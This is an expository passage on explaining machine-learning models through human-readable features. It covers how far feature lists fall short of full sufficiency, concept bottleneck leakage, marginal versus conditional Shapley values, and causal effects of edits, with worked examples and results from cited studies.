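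Features can be sufficient even when the feature map $h$ has no inverse. Many heart recordings have an average rate of 70, but a model that raises an alarm whenever the average exceeds 100 gives the same output for all of them. The same is true for any other average $z$, so $f(h^{-1}(z))$ has a definite value for this model. The average rate is not sufficient for the earlier model that detects irregular rhythms.

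*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) states a similar condition in terms of information. It requires $I(Y; X_j \mid C) = 0$ for every raw feature $X_j$, where $C$ is the readable concepts and $Y$ is the output. Someone who knows the concepts then learns nothing more about the output from $X_j$, and someone who understands how the model handles one object also understands how it handles every other object with the same concepts. As written, though, the condition checks the raw features one at a time, while sufficiency requires that all of them together add nothing. For example, if the output depends on whether two random pixels differ, neither pixel alone carries any information about it, so the condition can hold for useless concepts.

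### The most that the features can account for

Few practical lists are fully sufficient, so it helps to know how far short one falls. Write $\mathbb{E}[f \mid z]$ for the average output over all inputs with features $z$. The distance of any output from the overall average then splits into two parts:

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}f = \bigl(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f \mid z]\bigr) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z] - \mathbb{E}f\bigr).$$

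Square both sides and average over all inputs. The cross term disappears, because among inputs with the same features the second bracket is constant and the first averages zero. This leaves

$$\operatorname{Var} f = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f \mid z)\bigr].$$

The first term measures how much the average output differs between groups of inputs with different features. The second measures how much the output varies among inputs with the same features.

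The same argument works with any function $g(z)$ in place of the overall average:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f - g(z))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f \mid z)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z] - g(z))^2\bigr].$$

So no function of the features can have a mean squared error below the within-group variance. An explanation in $z$ alone can account for at most the first term's share of $\operatorname{Var} f$.

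Suppose a classifier returns 1 for sharp photographs of faces and 0 for blurred ones, and ignores everything else. The feature list contains only "smiling". Half the faces smile, and 80% of the smiling faces are sharp, compared with 20% of the unsmiling ones, perhaps because people smile for posed portraits. The gap is the classifier's actual output minus the value that the features account for.

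| Face | Share of all faces | Output | Average for faces with the same feature | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling, sharp | 40% | 1 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Smiling, blurred | 10% | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Not smiling, sharp | 10% | 1 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| Not smiling, blurred | 40% | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Half the outputs are 1 and half are 0, so their variance is 0.25. The two group averages each lie 0.3 from the overall average of 0.5, which gives a variance of 0.09. Smiling accounts for 0.09 of the 0.25, or 36%. The other 0.16 is variation within the groups. The gaps average zero in each group, so an analyst who only averages explanations over the whole collection will not notice them.

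The ceiling depends on the collection as well as the model. For the same classifier, smiling would account for nothing if smiling and unsmiling faces were equally often sharp, and for 100% if all the smiling faces were sharp and all the others blurred.

A missing feature can also reduce the attributions of the listed features to zero, so a low ceiling doesn't imply that the model makes little use of them. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that combines independent yes-or-no concepts by exclusive or, so that its output is 1 when an odd number of them are present. If the list omits just one concept, the rest predict the output no better than chance. The ceiling is then 0% and every listed concept gets an attribution of zero, even though changing any one of them would flip the output.

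### How the methods hide the gap

The blurred smiling face scores 0, which is 0.5 below average. Given a large collection, cohort Shapley assigns +0.3 to smiling, because learning that the face smiles raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.8. A linear surrogate gives the same answer, and so does Latent SHAP with a narrow Gaussian kernel and a latent dataset of ordinary photographs. In each case the average of 0.5 plus the attributions equals the method's estimate of 0.8, not the actual score of 0. Bitton and colleagues estimate the output even for the full coalition, where they could have used the known $f(x)$.

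Using the known output would not fix the explanation, because it would force the attributions to sum to −0.5. Smiling is the only feature on the list, so it would get the full −0.5, and the reader would conclude that the smile had lowered the score. With several features, the regression would spread the gap among them, as in the four-point example.

With a generator, the attributions depend on how it draws the features that the list omits. A generator that makes only sharp faces would give smiling an attribution of 0, and the redrawn face would score 1 although the real one scores 0. A generator that reproduces the population's mix of sharp and blurred faces would again give smiling +0.3. If its edits don't change sharpness, the image-editing version by de Mijolla and colleagues handles this face best, giving smiling 0 and the "unlabelled" bar −0.5. Hide and Seek and OCCAM report a separate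 drop in output for each feature, so the reader has no total to compare with the prediction.

A simple remedy is to report the gap on its own line. The explanation would start at the average of 0.5, add 0.3 for smiling, subtract 0.8 for everything the features leave out, and arrive at the true output of 0. This takes no extra runs of the model, because $f(x)$ is the prediction the user asked about. The reader can then see that something is missing, but not what it is.

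### Measuring the remainder

An analyst can estimate the ceiling with only $h$, $f$ and a collection of inputs. The analyst draws pairs of photographs with the same features, averages the squared difference between their outputs, and halves it. This estimates the within-group variance, as long as each combination of features is as common among the pairs as it is in the collection. In the example, two smiling faces get different outputs 32% of the time, and half of 0.32 is the expected 0.16.

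With 39 attributes, few pairs of photographs would match exactly. The alternative is to fit a surrogate and measure how much of the variance it explains on new photographs. Apart from sampling error, this is a lower bound on the most that any function of the features could explain, so a low figure can mean either that the features are inadequate or that the surrogate is too simple.

Yeh and colleagues propose a completeness score for concepts found in a hidden layer of a network. They train a small network to rebuild the layer's activations from the concept scores, run the rest of the original network on the result, and compare the two accuracies:

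$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the original network} - \text{chance}}.$$

For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, four concepts achieved a score of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. The explanation is longer than the number of concepts suggests, because the small network receives the strength of each concept in every ten-word stretch of the review, which is far more than four numbers. The score also measures how often the small network's labels are correct, rather than how often they match the original network's.

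Yeh and colleagues also use the Shapley formula to divide the score among the concepts, a method they call ConceptSHAP. The published shares for the four film-review concepts add up to 0.90, but they should add up to 0.97 under the formula's efficiency property.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement with the model as its target. It defines the model completeness error as the smallest root-mean-square difference between $f$ and any function of the concepts. For a model that outputs a single number, the square of this error is the within-group variance, so in the sharpness example the error is $\sqrt{0.16} = 0.4$.

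Kůr and colleagues' guarantees assume a decoder that rebuilds a hidden layer from the concepts. If the rest of the network can amplify a change in that layer by at most a factor $L$, the completeness error is at most $L$ times the decoder's reconstruction error. Attribute detectors for faces come without a decoder, so the definition of completeness error applies to these one-way maps but the guarantee doesn't. They also prove that the error of a set of attributions is at most the gap between the attributions' sum and the rebuilt model's output, plus the gap between the rebuilt model and the original. Many methods bring the first gap to zero, leaving only the second in the bound.

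Kůr and colleagues tested five ways of finding concepts on an image classifier. They also fitted new functions directly to the concepts, without the decoder, but this reduced the error by at most about 9%. Most of the error therefore seems to come from information that the concepts lack, although a better function may exist.

In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) split a classifier's behaviour into a labelled and an unlabelled part to find out what the remainder consists of.

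1. Run the classifier on images with attribute labels, and fit a sparse linear model that predicts its chosen class from the attributes.
2. Keep those weights fixed and add a second linear model that uses the network's internal features, restricted to a small number of directions.
3. Look at the images that score highest and lowest on each direction, and try to name what they have in common.

The analyst fits the attributes first because fitting both parts together would let the second copy the network's last layer, which could leave the attributes with nothing to explain.

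They applied this to a scene classifier with 112 attributes, such as "sky" and "bed". They took the performance of a linear model that used all the internal features as the attainable maximum.

| Task | Outputs matched with attributes alone | Attainable maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indoor or outdoor | 95.7% | 97.7% |
| 16 scene categories | 46.2% | 78.0% |

The attributes sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling were enough for the first task. For the second, eight extra directions raised the figure to more than 75%. With four directions, one responded most to castle-like buildings and another separated out pictures of people eating. An analyst could label both concepts and add them to the list of attributes. With only one or two directions, no clear meaning emerged.

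The drop from 95.7% to 46.2% overstates the difference, because ELUDE doesn't correct for chance and guessing is much easier with two classes. But 46.2% also overstates how well the attributes work across categories. They matched 99% of the outputs for homes and hotels, which are common in the test images, and none for seven of the 16 categories.

The choice of measure makes a large difference to how adequate a list appears. These are the values for "smiling" in the sharpness example, if the true label is whether the photograph is sharp:

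| Measure | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Outputs matched, as in ELUDE | 80% (50% by guessing) |
| Completeness score | 0.6 |
| Share of variance | 36% |
| Model completeness error | 0.4 |

### Longer lists and their readers

Adding a feature cannot lower the ceiling, and adding sharpness in the example would raise it to 100%. But people have to read the list of features. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, worked with social workers who screen reports of child abuse with the help of a linear model. Linear models are among the simplest, but this one had more than 400 features. People had chosen the features by hand and worded them in ordinary language (one read "role of child is sibling is FALSE"), yet the features caused most of the screeners' confusion and distrust.

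Zytek and colleagues also found that readers in different fields wanted different kinds of features. In online education, the most useful features were broad concepts such as participation. Security analysts preferred the original log entries, and surgeons found some aggregated features harder to interpret than the patient's signals. For the surgeons, at least, less aggregated features would be easier to read and lose less information.

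*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives more direct evidence on length. In the study, 125 people recruited online looked at photographs and said which concepts from a list of 8, 16 or 32 were present. They then saw scores for four scene classes, calculated from their answers, and guessed which class the model had chosen.

| Concepts shown | Concepts recognized | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the model's output |
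| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

Another group saw only example images from each class, without concepts, and guessed correctly 60.0% of the time. The test favored the concepts because it used only photographs for which the correct concept labels lead to the model's actual choice. Anyone who identified every concept correctly would have seen the highest score next to the right answer. So even where the concepts left no gap, people misread them and got more than a third of the answers wrong.

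When asked to trade simplicity against correctness, 82% of the participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying below 32, but note that developers debugging a model may accept more. The Latent SHAP experiment exceeds that limit with 39 facial attributes. An explanation could show the ten largest attributions and combine the rest into one number, reported separately from the gap.

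The list also depends on which labelled images are available. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two labelled datasets. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one dataset, and plaything and road with the other.

A high completeness score doesn't guarantee that a reader can use the concepts. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested usefulness by giving language models explanations of text classifiers and asking them to predict the classifiers' outputs on new texts. In the paper's example, concepts from singular value decomposition, a standard way to compress data, did better on several of the usual measures but were less useful for prediction. Non-negative matrix factorization, which allows no negative amounts of a concept, ranked first overall. The test used language models as readers, so the ranking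 may not hold for people.

*AnyBottle* (2026) tries to find fewer and more coherent concepts that still reproduce a black box's behaviour. It warns against treating a compact set of concepts as proof that the black box is free of problems.

### Building the features into the model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, suggests using models that people can understand directly instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten. She suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions".

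Rudin's argument applies more clearly to surrogates than to attributions, which describe one prediction and don't try to replace the model. Her practical case is strong for tabular data with meaningful features. A short list of rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

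For images, the leading proposal is the concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) builds one by resizing a layer of a network to have one unit per concept and training those units on the concept labels. The concept values are then sufficient for the prediction by construction. The final stage accepts any set of concept values as input, so Kernel SHAP can run it on hybrids without an inverse.

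A bottleneck of ten clinical concepts did not reduce accuracy in predicting the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays. The error was 0.418, against 0.441 for a standard network. This is a favourable case, because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the severity grade. Koh and colleagues also trained bottleneck models to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes. Their error rates ranged from 19.9% to 24.3%, depending on the training method, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

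The guarantee of sufficiency applies to the numbers in the bottleneck, which may encode more than the concepts they are named after. A value of 0.7 or 0.8 for "black wings" can contain information about the species that has nothing to do with wings, an effect called leakage. When Ramaswamy and colleagues applied ELUDE to one of these bird models, the human-labelled attributes matched only 29.4% of its outputs, barely more than the 26.6% for an ordinary network. Noisy labels may partly explain the low figure. Koh and colleagues considered the bird labels so unreliable that they replaced each photograph's labels with the majority labels for its species.

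Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how far leakage can go. Many recent bottleneck models compute their concept scores as $W_c e(x)$, where $e(x)$ is an image embedding, and then predict the class with a second linear layer $W_f$. The two steps combine into one:

$$W_f W_c\, e(x) = W e(x).$$

If there are at least as many concepts as dimensions in the embedding, $W_c$ can preserve all the embedding's information, and $W_f$ can then produce any linear classifier, whatever the concepts are. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes". In both cases the model still classified more than 85% of images correctly in a test with 100 classes. The scores for these concepts were almost sufficient to determine the classifier's output, but they didn't explain it.

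A short list of concepts limits how much information the features can carry beyond what their names describe, because eight concepts supply only eight numbers. This is a second reason to prefer short lists, but a shorter list also limits how much of the model's predictions the features can explain.

Tapli and colleagues instead inserted a non-linear step before the concept scores, so that the two layers no longer merge. Accuracy with irrelevant concepts then fell by about 25 percentage points, which shows that the choice of concepts now matters. But it was still roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing, so a good deal of information still leaks through the irrelevant concepts. With relevant concepts, the modified model reached 85.5%, against 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same embedding. On a harder test with 365 kinds of scene, the modified model reached 35.4% and the linear classifier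 47.3%.

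## Whether a feature deserves credit when the model only responds to something that accompanies it

In the sharpness example, the classifier responds only to sharpness, but averaging over cases credits a blurred smiling face with +0.3 for its smile. If we edit out the smile without changing the blur, the score stays at 0, so the smile has no effect.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The +0.3 is how much our expectation of the score should rise when we learn that a face is smiling. The 0 is how much the score would change if this person stopped smiling and the rest of the photograph stayed the same. Someone who reads +0.3 as the effect of that edit will wrongly conclude that smiling itself raises the score.

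### What separates the two numbers

Let $z$ be 1 for a smiling face and 0 for any other, and let $u$ stand for everything else in the photograph, so the score is $f(z,u)$. The difference in average score between smiling and unsmiling faces splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid z{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid z{=}0] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(1,u) - f(0,u) \mid z{=}1]}_{\text{own effect}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(0,u) \mid z{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[f(0,u) \mid z{=}0]}_{\text{accompaniment}}.$$

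The own effect is what the smiling faces would lose on average if they stopped smiling. The accompaniment is how far apart the two groups would still be if nobody smiled. Here the total difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and all of it is accompaniment. (The attribution is only half of this because it compares smiling faces with the whole collection, half of which smiles.)

The accompaniment is zero if nothing off the list both varies with the feature and changes the output. Averaging and editing then agree on the feature's average effect, though an individual face may respond differently. A sufficient list guarantees zero accompaniment but isn't necessary for it. For example, if smiling and unsmiling faces were sharp equally often, both methods would correctly give smiling zero, even though the list would still miss everything the classifier responds to.

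An accompanying feature can also reverse the sign of a feature's apparent effect. Suppose the score is 0.3, plus 0.6 for a sharp photograph, minus 0.2 for a smile. Removing a smile always raises the score by 0.2, but smiling faces score 0.16 higher on average because more of them are sharp.

### The dispute over unused variables

Researchers have mostly argued about this for tables, where it is clear which columns a model uses and which it ignores. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that an ignored column should get no credit. Their example is a model that returns $x_1$, in data where $x_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. When both are 1, the conditional value function gives each variable 1/4, while the marginal one gives $x_1$ 1/2 and $x_2$ nothing.

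Janzing and colleagues trace the difference to observing a value versus setting it. Observing that $x_2 = 1$ also reveals that $x_1 = 1$, so the expected output rises. If someone sets $x_2$ to 1, $x_1$ keeps its usual distribution and the expected output doesn't change. The marginal value function describes what happens when someone sets the inputs in the coalition. Janzing and colleagues therefore consider it the right definition, although Lundberg and Lee had introduced it as an approximation. They regard efforts to estimate the conditional version more accurately as misguided.

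The null player property guarantees zero credit only to features that never change the value function. Learning $x_2$ changes the conditional value function, so a Shapley value can credit $x_2$ even though the model doesn't use it. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call for an axiom about the model itself, named Dummy, which requires a feature's attribution to be zero if changing the feature never changes the output. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* proposes a weaker version, which requires zero only if the data distribution does not depend on the feature either.

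Sundararajan and Najmi worry that, in a fairness audit, a conditional explanation could suggest that a model uses a sensitive feature even though its developer left that feature out, as the rules require. They show this with a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten measurements. Fitting gave seven of them a weight of zero, but conditional Shapley values credited all seven. Correlation is only part of the reason; exact matches are also rare among 442 patients with continuous measurements. If a patient shares no value with anyone else, whichever feature is added to the coalition first gets all the credit, so all ten end up with equal shares even if they are uncorrelated.

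Mase and colleagues are also concerned with fairness but reach the opposite conclusion. They concede that crediting an unused variable misleads a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. But leaving race out of a model doesn't reliably prevent unfair treatment, because other variables can stand in for it. COMPAS did not receive defendants' race, so a method that satisfied Dummy would have given race zero credit for every defendant.

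Mase and colleagues want an audit to reveal the effect of whatever accompanies a feature, while the others want an explanation to exclude it. Both have a point, because a lender's decisions can fall unequally on two groups even when race gets an attribution of zero, and race can get a large attribution even if changing it on a form wouldn't change any decision.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice should depend on the purpose, and they give an example for each side. For the marginal definition, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them, in that order, to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster with marginal rankings than with conditional ones. This is what we should expect, because in a linear model the marginal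 Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i),$$

which is exactly how much the output falls when $x_i$ moves to its average $\mu_i$. The test therefore illustrates the difference between the definitions more than it decides between them.

Chen and colleagues' example for the conditional definition uses gene activity in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes because they gave some credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. But the researcher here wants to learn about biology and uses the model only as a means to do so. Chen and colleagues also note that an Elastic Net, a more common choice for such data, already spreads its weights over correlated genes, so the marginal definition can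 then serve the same purpose.

Papers don't label the two definitions consistently, so it is safer to check a paper's formula than its label. Chen and colleagues call them "interventional" (marginal) and "observational" (conditional), and list Aas and Frye among those who use the observational one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which compares both definitions in a fairness audit, lists Aas and Frye under "interventional".

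### What "used" means when the model receives none of the features

Neither side's position carries over unchanged when the map is one-way. The model receives none of the readable features, so strictly speaking it uses none of them, and they have no input columns that we could change to test whether Dummy applies.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real features of an object from the copies that an algorithm receives as inputs. In a table, an analyst can change the copy of one feature and leave the others alone, without knowing how the real features influence each other. A smile in a photograph has no copy of its own among the pixels, so the analyst has to change the photograph and needs some idea of how it would look with or without the smile.

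Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define use in this way. For a yes-or-no concept $C$ and a process $g$ that produces images $I$, the causal concept effect is

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C{=}1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C{=}0)].$$

The $do$ notation, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets the concept instead of observing it. Without the $do$, the formula gives the plain association, which is 0.6 in the sharpness example.

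The process $g$ is part of the definition, so a concept is "used" if the output responds to the kind of edit $g$ makes. Pasting a cut-out car into a street scene is a simpler process than the one that puts cars on real streets, and a classifier may respond differently to the two. Goyal and colleagues also assume that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which fails for mutually exclusive concepts such as blond and black hair.

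As with edits to a person's apparent sex, an edit should leave alone whatever the feature doesn't cause, including confounders, which influence both the feature and the output. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's total effect from its direct effect. The edit should let the feature's own consequences change to measure the total effect, or hold them fixed to measure the direct effect. For example, a real smile narrows the eyes. An edit that adds a smile but leaves the eyes wide open measures the direct effect of the mouth, on a face that may look odd.

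### Correlated features that are both on the list

The accompanying things are off the list, so an obvious remedy is to add them. If the analyst adds "sharp", nothing off the list affects the score any more. Whether the smile then loses its credit depends on the method. The table gives the smile's attribution for the blurred smiling face, assuming plenty of data and, for Latent SHAP, a narrow Gaussian kernel and ordinary photographs.

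| Method | List: smiling | List: smiling, sharp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohort Shapley | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Latent SHAP | +0.30 | 0 |
| Linear surrogate | +0.30 | 0 |
| Editing the smile | 0 | 0 |

Cohort Shapley still credits the smile because in one of the two orders the smile is added first, before the blur is known. Latent SHAP combines the smile with both sharp and blurred backgrounds in the collection's proportions, so the smile adds nothing in either order. Latent SHAP therefore treats an accompanying feature as Janzing and colleagues would if it is on the list, and as Mase and colleagues would if it is not. A reader who sees only the attributions can't tell which treatment produced a given number.

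Chen and colleagues describe the effect of correlation as splitting the credit. They use the model $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ and explain the case where all three features equal 1, with every average at 0. If only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated, with coefficient $\rho$ and normally distributed values, the conditional attributions work out to

$$\phi_1 = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = 2 + \rho/2, \qquad \phi_3 = 3 - \rho/2.$$

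At $\rho = 0$, the conditional attributions match the weights. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the attributions to $x_2$ and $x_3$ both approach 2.5, because each feature then nearly determines the other. The marginal attributions stay at 1, 2 and 3 for every $\rho$.

Mase and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the credit can make an audit misleading. Two strongly related features may both look unimportant because they share one effect. If only one of them is a protected characteristic, listing both can make it look less important than it is. Chen and colleagues saw credit shift in this way when they explained a model that used four features to predict death within five years for 25,535 people. When they added body mass index, which the model didn't use, to the list of features, it received credit and the other features lost some.

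The right treatment may also depend on why two features go together. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) computes Shapley values by setting features instead of observing them, and counts the influence of one feature on another. The result equals the marginal values if a common cause produces both features, and the conditional values if each feature influences the other. An analyst therefore needs causal knowledge about the listed features, which neither $f$ nor $h$ provides.

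### Images with a deliberate confounder

Mase and colleagues doubt that a contest between algorithms can settle which definition of importance is right, because a contest needs agreed correct answers. The experiments that follow treat the effect of an edit as the correct answer. They can show how badly association does as a substitute for measuring what the model uses, but not that association is the wrong thing to measure.

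Goyal and colleagues generated images of a single bar, either horizontal or vertical and either red or green. They trained a network to classify the bar's orientation and varied how often each orientation was red. They could redraw any bar in the other colour, so they could measure the effect of colour exactly.

| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True effect of colour | Association | TCAV |
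| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the network ignored colour completely, but red bars still scored 0.21 higher for "horizontal". If the two orientations are equally common, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so any accurate classifier would score red bars about 0.2 higher, whether it used colour heavily or ignored it.

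The pattern was similar for photographs. The team pasted the same object into pictures of bathrooms and showers, chosen because networks confuse them. With easier pairs, the network learned to ignore the object. When 60% of the bathrooms and 40% of the showers contained the object, its true effect was 0.13 and the association was 0.23. At 99% and 1%, the true effect was 0.69 and the association was 0.84. The association was higher than the true effect in every published setting because the experiments were designed so that the object or colour always pointed towards the class it accompanied. The association can also have the wrong sign, as the example with a sharpness bonus and a smile penalty shows.

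Goyal and colleagues also tried to estimate the effect with a variational autoencoder, a generator that here takes the concept and the class label as inputs. When it drew pairs of new bars that differed only in colour, the estimates were close, for instance 0.59 against a true effect of 0.58. When it redrew existing images in the other colour, the estimate was only 0.30 in the same setting, and 0.04 in another where the true effect was 0.39. Editing measures the right quantity, but a weak editor can still give a less accurate estimate than the association would.

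They suggest two checks for when the true effect is unknown. The estimated effect of the class label should be large, and the estimated effect of a random tag unrelated to the image should be near zero. On coloured digits, their generator produced an estimated effect of 0.003 for the random tag. Failing these checks suggests that an estimate is substantially wrong, though passing them doesn't prove it is right.

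### Restaurant reviews that people rewrote

Text allows a harder test because people can edit it. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) collected 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to change one aspect of each: the food, service, ambiance or noise. A worker might make a rude waiter friendly without changing the praise for the lobster. This produced 15,089 texts in total. Five other workers labelled each text, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

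The pairs show directly what a sentiment classifier responds to. Changing the service from bad to good raised the star rating predicted by a classifier based on the language model BERT by 1.42 on average, while human readers raised theirs by 0.98. For food, the figures were 1.90 and 1.84. The classifier therefore gave service more weight than the readers did, and an explanation should reveal this kind of error.

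Abraham and colleagues then used several explanation methods to predict how the classifier's output would change for each edit. The output is a list of five probabilities, one per star rating. The table gives three kinds of error for BERT.

| Method | Overall distance | Error in direction | Error in size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Association | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
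| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| One matched real review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Surrogate | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The surrogate is a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspects. To estimate an edit's effect, it changes one aspect and holds the other three fixed, unlike the association. The matched review is a real review that has the aspects the edited text should have. Both methods need only $h$ and $f$, so they would work with any one-way map. Neither was accurate, but on most measures both did better than methods with access to the network's internals. A version of ConceptSHAP adapted to this task had a larger overall distance than random guessing.

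The association came closer to the matched review in overall distance than the bar experiment might suggest. One reason is that a single matched review is a noisy comparison, since it also differs in length, style and everything else the four aspects don't cover. On a simpler task with only positive and negative reviews, the matched review had an error of 0.19 and the association had an error of 0.51.

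### Matching real cases or writing new ones

Matching is a standard way to estimate effects in medicine and economics. To estimate how a smile affects the model's score for one face, the analyst finds an unsmiling face that is otherwise as similar as possible and compares the two scores. The model runs only on real photographs, as Mase and colleagues would want.

The result depends on what "similar" covers. Suppose the analyst matches the blurred smiling face to unsmiling faces using a list that omits sharpness. One in five of the matches will be sharp, so their average score is 0.2 and removing the smile appears to *raise* the score by 0.2. If the analyst instead compares whole photographs and finds an equally blurred match, the estimate is 0, which is correct. Matching can therefore account for properties that aren't on the list if the measure of similarity is sensitive to them.

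Gat and colleagues trained such a measure for the restaurant reviews. They had ChatGPT rewrite reviews with one aspect changed, then trained a network to place each review close to its correct rewrites and far from rewrites that changed the wrong aspect. Once trained, the network searches for matches among real reviews without ChatGPT, up to 1,000 times faster than generating new texts. They compared this method with other matching rules and with running the classifier directly on generated rewrites. The errors are averages over three measures, five language models and 24 kinds of edit.

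| Text used for comparison | One text | Ten texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random review with the wanted value of the changed aspect | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Review that matches on all the aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Review found by the trained measure | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Rewrite by ChatGPT, given three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rewrite by a smaller model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Generated rewrites had roughly half the error of the best matches. The smaller model had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of human edits that served as the reference, but ChatGPT did nearly as well with three examples. People wrote the reference texts, so this is better evidence for editing than the Hide and Seek benchmark, where both the method and the reference covered up pixels.

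The matches were poor mainly because there were only about 730 reviews to choose from, and few were good candidates. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written edits to the candidates, the error of the trained measure fell from 0.52 to 0.09, so the measure usually picked out a good match when there was one. Even ten random reviews gave a lower error than one review that matched on every aspect, which suggests that much of the error with a single match is noise that averaging reduces.

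Gat and colleagues also prove that no method that works only from observed data can guarantee an order-faithful ranking. A ranking is order-faithful if it places one edit above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect. For any process that generates the data, they construct another that produces the same observations but contains a hidden confounder that reverses the order of two effects. The method gives the same ranking for both processes, so it must be wrong for one of them.

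Their theorem also states that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, but the proof relies on those counterfactuals having the right output on average, which may not hold in practice. A matched review comes from observed data too, so matching has this guarantee only if the similarity measure captures every confounder.

These experiments all change one concept at a time. In 2026, Canizales and colleagues extended the causal approach to sets of concepts. They look for sets whose removal changes a prediction, and for the smallest sets that preserve it when every other concept on the list is erased from the network's internal representation. For some correctly classified images, keeping only "harbour" preserved the label "ship", and keeping only "forest" preserved "deer".

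The network seems to recognize ships and deer by their surroundings, but the erasure may not separate a concept from what accompanies it. Canizales and colleagues derive each concept's direction from captions and acknowledge that erasing one concept can change the strength of others. If the directions for "harbour" and "ship" overlap, keeping the harbour also keeps some of the ship. The two are then still mixed inside the network, where this is harder to see than in an edited photograph.

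### Suppressor variables

A smile can be associated with a model's output without affecting it. Conversely, a suppressor feature can affect the output even though it carries no information about the right answer by itself, because it helps the model remove noise from another feature.

Suppose a classifier recognizes blond hair in photographs taken in bright or dim light. Let hair colour be 0 (dark) or 1 (blond) and lighting be 0 (dim) or 1 (bright), with all four combinations equally common. Blond hair and bright light both make hair look brighter, so let hair brightness be the sum of hair colour and lighting. Let the brightness of the wall behind the person equal the lighting. A classifier that returns hair brightness minus wall brightness is always right. For a dark-haired person in bright light, it returns 1 − 1 = 0.

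| What the analyst does | Change in the score |
| --- | --- |
| Compares the average scores for dim and bright walls | 0 |
| Darkens only the wall in this photograph | +1 |
| Dims the light on the whole scene | 0 |

The association doesn't reflect the wall's role at all, although the classifier couldn't work without the wall. Editing the wall alone reveals that role. Dimming the light changes the hair and the wall together, and the two changes cancel. An analyst who lists "lighting" as a readable feature could therefore get 0 or +1 from an edit, depending on whether the editing software relights the person or only the background.

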